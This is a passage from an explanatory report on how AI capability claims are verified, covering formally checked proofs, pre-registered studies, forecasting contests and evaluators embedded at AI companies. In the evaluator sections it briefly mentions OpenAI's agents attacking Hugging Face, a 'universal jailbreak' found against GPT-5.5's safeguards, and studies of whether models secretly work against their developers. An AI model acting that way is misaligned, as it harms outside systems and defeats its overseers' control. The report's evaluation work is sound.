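| Claimed as solutions of special cases | 27% of the 372, or about 100 |
| Manuscripts | 722 |
| Proofs withdrawn within a day | 3 |
| Other proofs repaired by 10 October | 14 |
| Results with published prompts | 10 |

The published figures for Lean proofs differ because people counted different things. Buzzard's 45% is the share of the 722 manuscripts (about 325) that came with some Lean code. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of results had a complete Lean certificate, but do not make clear whether they counted problems (about 156) or manuscripts (about 303). Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says about a third of the results have formal proofs.

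A paper with "some Lean code" may not have a machine-checked proof of its main result. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims a full proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "Lean code included" next to that paper could easily have thought the proof of the conjecture had been checked in Lean.

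At the other extreme, the formal statement of the result on zeta zeros is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for rigging. An outsider has also replicated the Lean check. But on 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems, and a month later Buzzard noted that many of the results still hadn't gone through his tests systematically.

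OpenAI withdrew three preprints less than 24 hours after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the three papers had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean catches such errors, because more than half of all the manuscripts had no Lean code. The 14 repairs are unremarkable, because repairs are normal in research mathematics, according to Leech and colleagues.

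TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 problems tried, so the 372 represents a success rate of 9.3%, or 5.9% for claimed full solutions. Without the number of attempts, a reader might assume that the model can solve most of the open problems it is given. The rate is still remarkable for problems that specialists had failed to solve, but a mathematician who gives the model similar problems should expect it to fail on about 91% of them.

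The number of problems attempted, 4,000, also affects how many of the unchecked results are right. Suppose the model writes a plausible but wrong proof for every problem it can't solve, and OpenAI's own review lets 1% of these through. (Both assumptions are invented.) With 4,000 problems, about 37 of the 372 published results would be wrong. If the model had produced 372 results from only 400 problems, the same review would have let through fewer than one wrong proof on average. A complete Lean proof of the right statement avoids this problem, because its correctness doesn't depend on how many other problems the model failed to solve.

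Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. Including failed attempts raises this to about $1,100 to $11,000 per success, if each failure cost as much as a success.

OpenAI says that almost all the results came from a single AI agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The result on zeta zeros was an exception. Prompts are public for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell whether the others contained useful hints, and they can't check by rerunning the model because it is unreleased. A success rate also depends on who chose the problems. Leech and colleagues cite a rate of 45% for an earlier OpenAI announcement, but that rate is comparable with the one for these results only if the two sets of problems were equally hard.

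### Conjectures picked at random

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, tested OpenAI's public models on conjectures from recent mathematics preprints. They used language models to remove conjectures that weren't really open, which left 1,924, then drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200. The conjectures it couldn't resolve went to Sol Pro, and those still unresolved went to GPT-6 Astra Pro, along with the earlier attempts.

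In the first pass, Sol proposed answers to 82 of the 200 conjectures, at a median cost of about a dollar. After three passes, the models had proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, leaving 75 conjectures unresolved. A fresh copy of the same model then reviewed each answer and accepted 84% of them, or about 105, which is a little over half of the 200 conjectures. Sampling alone gives that share a margin of error of seven percentage points either way.

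No expert checked the answers, so the true rate could be lower. Models of the same family can share blind spots, as Nvidia's graders did at the olympiad. The answers were also less impressive than "half of all open conjectures" sounds. Of the accepted counterexamples from the first two passes, about 60% were "off-the-shelf", meaning examples that a specialist would try first, and the rest were standard constructions. (An AI model made these classifications too.)

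Some of the counterexamples worked only because the conjectures were carelessly worded. One refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element. Another was a graph with a single point, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". The mathematicians who posed those conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases. As with the faulty definition of a prime, the mathematics can be correct even if the statement isn't the one people cared about.

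These conjectures are newer and mostly less famous than OpenAI's problems, so the study's results can't be used to correct the 9.3%. Readers can still interpret the study's own rate because nobody could pick the conjectures after seeing which ones the models solved, the failures count, and the kind of problem is known. A company could report such a rate for an unreleased model by testing it on a random sample from a public list and publishing every outcome.

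Such a company could also formalise the successes, which has become much easier. Quanta Magazine reported that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in early September 2026, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. But formalisations produced quickly can still be poor. In May Meta had published what it described as formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, and they were full of errors.

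### What five physicists added to a computer check

Yang–Mills theory describes the forces inside atomic nuclei. Physicists have used its quantum version for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. To win one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prizes, someone must supply that proof and also show that the theory has a "mass gap", a minimum energy for its particles.

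In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI brought a Lean-checked proof of the first half of the Yang-Mills problem to a group of outside experts, who hadn't asked for it. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* lists the physicist David Gross as chair and Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov as the other members. Because Lean had already checked the logic, they had little reason to recheck it. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions and statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the informal one.

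The committee found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question for a problem like this is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They also concluded that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

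Some scientists criticised the committee for keeping OpenAI's material private during the review. Its members still think a short, fixed delay is useful, because the proof can then be published with an account of what it establishes. But they accepted that a group shouldn't set the policy it applies, and released everything they still held, marked as unassessed. Five prominent physicists took weeks to examine one theorem, and nobody has assembled similar panels for the hundreds of results in the October release.

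### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, six weeks after OpenAI's partial result, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in a generalised form. Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic whose method figured in the Navier–Stokes dispute, had found the proof with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he released a four-page note and Lean code, but no paper. The code ran to about 17 million lines. Alpöge explained that written versions had come to more than 250,000 pages.

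With no readable argument, everything depended on the Lean check. Outsiders did it within about a day, according to Torres:

1. Andrew Sutherland of MIT and then Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon compiled the code.
2. Checkers compiled it again with independent versions of Lean, in case one version had a bug.
3. Two comparison programs, one of them comparator, confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. This ruled out the trick of changing a definition to make the statement trivially true.
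4. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof, as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The statement in Mathlib predated the proof, so Alpöge couldn't have tailored it to what Claude could prove. The communities certified the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, which is narrower than the generalised one he announced.

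A 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, also posted on 20 November, shows how much work the check saved. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems, which they had identified using AI models. The draft was a tiny fraction of the length of Alpöge's written versions, but its correctness was still in doubt after months of expert reading.

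Lean's check shows that the theorem is proved, but it can't separate Claude's contribution from Alpöge's, so it provides very little evidence of what Claude can do alone. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta, whose report Torres summarises, contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's results, most of which came from one prompt. The check also doesn't explain the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand, but wrote that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and that it would take years to distil the ideas.

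### Belief in the proofs and trust in the company

Many mathematicians accepted the October results long before anyone could have read them all. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects short signed comments from the first days. Tim Santens had considered the result on zeta zeros "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick from his paper with Sabine Braun in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems, and called the solutions deeply creative. According to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said one proof would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", mathematics' best-known prize.

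People chose whether to send in these comments, so they aren't a representative sample. Some contributors were more cautious. Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems, hadn't looked at any proof in detail. At a glance, the write-ups seemed to vary wildly in quality, and Wilton expected that checking and digesting them would take months.

In Proofs and Prompts, Wilton criticised OpenAI most harshly, writing that its release would be "a great way" to destroy the mathematical community if that were the company's aim. Wilton objected that OpenAI doesn't submit its results to journals, names no authors, and hasn't disclosed how it selected problems or how often its attempts failed. The total of 4,000 partly addresses the last complaint, but it doesn't show how often the model fails in a particular field, such as group theory. OpenAI had argued in August that naming human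 authors for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent who did the work. Wilton took the absence of names to imply that mathematics is no longer a human endeavour.

Bloom's two verdicts also show that someone can believe a result without trusting the company that announced it. He had called the 2025 claim a misrepresentation, but he described the August 2026 results as "big news". He ranked them above a counterexample to another Erdős conjecture that an OpenAI model had found in May, although he had helped verify that one. Meanwhile, the profession's objections to AI companies had grown stronger. In June the International Mathematical Union had endorsed the Leiden Declaration, which accuses them of using published research without consent and bypassing peer review.

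Specialists in formal proof were divided in much the same way, and some worry that too much Lean code is being written too quickly. Ten days after the October release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". They support formalising mathematics on a large scale, but warn that a rushed and badly coordinated effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

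## Pre-registered studies and forecasting contests

Many capability claims are statistical, so a program can't check them the way it can check a proof. Whether a chatbot can pass for a person, or whether AI makes programmers faster, depends on how a group of people behave, and researchers can analyse data on that behaviour in many ways. Pre-registration means publishing a study's hypothesis, method and planned analysis before anyone knows the results. Researchers usually post the plan on a website that records the date, so readers can compare it with the finished paper.

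Pre-registration makes it harder to choose the analysis after seeing the data. Suppose an AI tool has no effect on programmers' speed. A researcher could measure hours, lines of code or finished tasks, drop the slowest people, and split the rest by experience. At the usual threshold, one analysis has a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. With 20 independent analyses, the chance that at least one finds something is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower. If a single planned analysis detects a real effect 90% of the time, a reader who starts at even odds should be 95% confident in the effect after a positive result, but only about 61% confident if the result is the best of 20 analyses.

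Pre-registration also helps when researchers leave failed studies unpublished. If 20 teams each run one honest study of the same useless tool, on average one will find an effect by luck. If only that team publishes, its paper looks like solid evidence. A public registry would list all 20 studies, so readers could ask what happened to the other 19.

A registered study can still set a poor task or recruit the wrong people. For example, it might quiz medical students to find out whether AI helps surgeons.

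### The Turing test of 2025

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine that both try to seem human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two pre-registered versions, one with 126 psychology students in San Diego and a repeat with 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Interrogators chatted with both partners at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

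The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human:

| System | Instructions | Students | Prolific workers | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot | none | 18% | 27% | 23% |
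| GPT-4o | basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The basic instructions were to convince the interrogator that the model was human, and they included recent news and the rules of the game. The persona prompt added instructions to play a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who used slang, wrote very short messages and didn't try hard to convince anyone.

Jones and Bergen had picked this persona and these two models after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The winners' scores from that study would have overstated their performance, as Chatbot Arena scores do when a developer picks the best of many variants. The researchers tested the winners again on new people, so luck in the selection can't explain the 73%.

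The registered criterion for passing was weaker than it sounds, because a system only needed a score that was not significantly below 50%, the score it would get if interrogators guessed at random. A small sample makes passing easier, since almost any shortfall is then insignificant. With basic instructions, GPT-4.5 fooled Prolific workers in 32 of 76 games (42%), which was not significantly below 50%. At the same rate over 147 games, the number the persona version played, it would have failed. Inattentive interrogators would also help a machine pass, so the researchers included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators could usually tell ELIZA from a person, so they weren't just guessing. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50% in both groups, so its pass doesn't depend on the weak criterion.

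People still disagree about what passing the Turing test shows. Turing thought that if nobody could tell a machine from a human, there would be no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. Critics have long replied that people are poor judges because they readily see a mind in simple programs. The study partly supports the critics. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and the reason they gave most often for their choices was linguistic style.

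Jones and Bergen concede that the test measures humanlikeness and not intelligence directly, but deny that the models passed only through simple tricks, because each had to seem more human than a real person. That argument isn't convincing if interrogators judge mainly by style, and the persona prompt raised the rate at which they judged GPT-4.5 to be human by 37 percentage points. The result is good evidence only that a suitably prompted model could pass for a stranger in a five-minute chat. Pre-registration made the statistics behind that claim more credible, but it didn't make the chat a test of reasoning.

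### Programmers who thought they were faster

In early 2025, the non-profit METR ran a randomised trial whose result almost nobody expected. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They finished 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

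The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists and machine-learning experts, whom METR offered money for accurate forecasts, predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the programmers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

Recording the forecasts beforehand showed that the result was a surprise, so nobody could claim to have known it all along. But a recorded forecast doesn't commit researchers to an analysis, and Becker and colleagues don't mention registering a plan for theirs. They had told the experts that they would compare average times. That simple comparison gives a slowdown of 34%. The published 19% comes from a regression:

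log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the programmer's own estimate of the time without AI, and ε is random error. The change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. The regression corrects for the coin flips, which by chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Programmers estimated that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other tasks.

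The regression nearly halved the estimated slowdown, and several other methods also showed one, so there is little reason to suspect that the researchers picked it to get a striking result. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, and the lower end is so close to zero that a small change in method could decide whether the slowdown is statistically significant. A registered plan would have fixed the method in advance. METR (2025) considered the slowdown less robust than its finding that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

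The 19% no longer describes current tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI cut the original group's time by an estimated 18% and the newcomers' by 4%. Both confidence intervals included zero, and the researchers consider the data unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than estimated. Pre-registering the analysis wouldn't have helped, because the people and tasks that would have shown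 the largest effect were missing from the data.

In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast, but the 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust such answers. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they had that trial in mind.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants also couldn't choose which tasks to hold back. But the pilot compares a newer model with an older one on a single task,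 so it can't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

### Contests about the future

In a forecasting contest, entrants give probabilities for future events, such as a company going public by a certain date. Contamination is impossible because the answers don't exist when entrants submit their forecasts, and the outcomes usually settle the questions without expert graders. A contest also has much of the discipline of a pre-registered study, because the organiser fixes the questions and scoring in advance and bad forecasts stay on the record.

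An absolute score means little, because anyone can be right about whether the sun will rise. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains, forecasters can only be measured against one another. The forecasting site Metaculus does this with a logarithmic score. When two sides forecast the same yes-or-no question, one side's score against the other is

100 × ln(p / q)

where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened and q is the probability the other side gave. If one side said 80% and the other 70%, the first gains 13 points. The rule rewards honesty, because forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they really believe. It is also harsh on overconfidence. Someone who gave 1% to an event that happened, when the opponent gave 50%, loses 391 points, and would need about 30 gains of 13 points to recover.

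Every season, Metaculus compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, roughly the difference between a forecast of 70.2% and one of 70.0%. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, roughly the difference between 70% and 57%, and 1.25 points in spring 2026.

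The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), but the p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way. As with the Turing test's passing criterion, failing to find a difference doesn't prove the two sides are equal. The bots' improvement since 2025 is much too large to be luck.

The tie is also between teams, not individuals. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. All 274 bots combined scored about 12 points per question lower than the professionals, so it matters how Metaculus picks the ten bots for the team. In the spring it picked them by their results on questions that the professionals didn't answer, which keeps lucky streaks from inflating the bot team's score.

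The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots, though *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* notes that bots can't win its prizes. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Cup that ended in September 2026, and that no AI had won before. On 20 August a bot was leading, followed by two people and then two more bots. Professionals took the top four places in the other contest, but the two contests are separate, and luck can affect the order at the top of either. The chance that at least one bot gets lucky also rises with the number of bots entered.

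A year after writing that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, Robert de Neufville (2026) judged them "close" in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. By then, de Neufville was working with an AI forecasting company. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July, using the institute's own benchmark, which includes forecasters with outstanding records.

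A bot's leaderboard rank doesn't show which model the bot uses, what its forecasts cost, whether it started from a betting market's price, or whether its maker adjusted it by hand between questions. The software added to the model can be substantial. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning makers combine several forecasts, correct them for habitual over- or underconfidence, and cap the most extreme probabilities. A bot's rank is therefore evidence about the whole bot, much as Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 was a score for the model and its adapter together. Metaculus also runs models itself with one fixed prompt, which better shows what the model contributes.

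### Why companies seldom register their tests

AI developers rarely pre-register capability tests, though nobody appears to have counted how often they do. OpenAI does not appear to have published a plan before releasing its launch scores for o3 and Astra, nor does Meta appear to have done so for Llama 4. The closest equivalents come from outside the companies. For example, First Proof's contributors wrote statements about each problem's difficulty before the test.

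In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered those conditions in advance. They also ask for predictions about how well models will perform in the near future. The standard doesn't require registration, but they cite a checklist for rigorous evaluations that recommends registering the analysis.

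The main objection is that models change faster than study plans. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies test on tight commercial schedules. METR's first trial was out of date within months, and its second ran into trouble partly because programmers started using AI agents while it was under way. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

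The objection is much stronger against long trials than against registration, which adds little time to a study. Jones and Bergen tested a version of GPT-4.5 dated 27 February 2025 and published two registered studies of it by the end of March. A plan also needn't name a model. A company could commit to running its next release on certain benchmarks, with a stated harness and number of attempts, and to publishing every score. Metaculus similarly lets new bots enter each season under rules it has already announced.

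Registered plans can also be wrong. A company that had registered ARC-AGI-3's standard harness would have committed to software that deleted the model's reasoning after every move. The company could still report the registered result and add a second one, labelled as a later change, just as the ARC Prize Foundation published both of Astra's scores.

A company can run a benchmark privately, see that its model does well, and then register a plan to run the same benchmark. This may take only an afternoon, while secretly running a trial twice would mean recruiting people twice. If the company already has the benchmark, the date on the plan is therefore very weak evidence that the plan came before the results. Registration is stronger evidence when the company couldn't have seen the results because the test needs new participants, concerns future events, or uses questions that an outsider holds.

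## Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models

To check a company's announcement on launch day, an outsider who holds the test questions must run them on the model before its release. Third-party evaluators do this by agreement with the developer. Two of them are METR, which ran the trials with programmers, and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive the people who run them. The access a company gives evaluators limits what they can confirm.

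### Four degrees of access

An evaluator who uses the public interface sees the same product as a customer, which is enough to confirm whether it can do a task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI ability. But public access isn't enough to confirm a claim about an unreleased model, and a public model may refuse a task it could do.

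With early access, an evaluator can confirm that a specific version of a model reached a given score before anyone can buy it. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company reported that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 (versions saved during training) and final launch candidates. It named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Early access doesn't show that customers will get the version that was tested, so the evaluator has to repeat the test after release, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with o3.

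Reasoning records and internal results help an evaluator find out whether a model solved a problem or found a way around it, and whether the company ran the test once or thirty times. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. With this access, evaluators can confirm a claim about attempts or methods if the records are complete.

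An evaluator who works inside the company can talk to staff and inspect its systems, and so has the best chance of finding out whether the information it discloses is complete. The evaluator can also test claims about the company, such as how much AI speeds up its research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some risks. It gives the example of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which arose much earlier in development.

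### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

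Three of these arrangements have the most detailed published terms. The table draws on Anthropic's terms as quoted in Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. It also draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the extracts in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

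| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
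| What the company may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto for Anthropic | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

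All three evaluators may tell the public about the redactions. METR can also say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI wants evaluators to give it time to fix problems before they publish, one of the seven principles reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

The companies set most of the scope of these evaluations. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. OpenAI plans to give METR a little more freedom, since METR would choose its own priorities within the subject OpenAI picked, its largest reinforcement-learning run.

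Critics objected that OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce agrees with the critics on the facts and writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

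Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing and supplies the devices. Goodfire's independence is less clear. It will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for their budgets, but they need the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the institute's experts found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. The US institute, CAISI, has tested several American models with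 some safeguards switched off. Both institutes can handle results too dangerous to publish, but each belongs to a government with an interest in its country's AI industry.

The outside evaluators at OpenAI will mostly study whether its models misbehave and whether its monitoring would detect it. Very little of the planned work would check a score published on launch day. METR's work at Anthropic has come closer to testing a capability claim.

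### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but only someone with the private report could see how close the estimate was to two.

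METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR then made its own estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with a team equal to about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used free tokens. It compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved on an index of many benchmarks before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and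 including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

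For this assessment Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Under the terms announced in October, redactions are supposed to be limited to much narrower categories, and readers will be able to judge those terms by what is redacted in later reports. For now, a reader who accepts the figure of two is relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, since METR has less reason to understate the figure, but the reader still hasn't seen the evidence.

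### How METR's time horizon works

METR's best-known measurement needs much less access. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. The method has three steps, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains:

1. People attempt the tasks, most of them in software, and METR records how long they take.
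2. The model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of 40 hours, and suppose that β is 1 (an invented value). It would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 10 hours, half of those that take 40 hours, and 20% of those that take 160 hours. The horizon doesn't describe how long the model itself works. A model might finish a 40-hour task in one hour, or fail at it in one hour.

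METR updated its results in November 2026. Faisal (2026), crediting the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year.

METR's time horizon estimates have very wide error ranges. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives METR's estimate as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is about 11 times the bottom, which is three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the current pace. The trend over many models is therefore much better established than any one model's horizon, and two models released a few months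 apart may be impossible to rank.

One cause is a shortage of long tasks. If a model solves nearly everything in the set, evaluators can't estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR enlarged the set in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models' horizons, and most of the new figures fell within the old error ranges (METR, 2026). Its progress report the next month described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). Small choices in the analysis then start to matter. When METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, recent models' horizons dropped by up to 20%, while earlier models' changed less (METR, 2026). The November update added tasks estimated to take people far longer, so the newest figures also depend on those time estimates.

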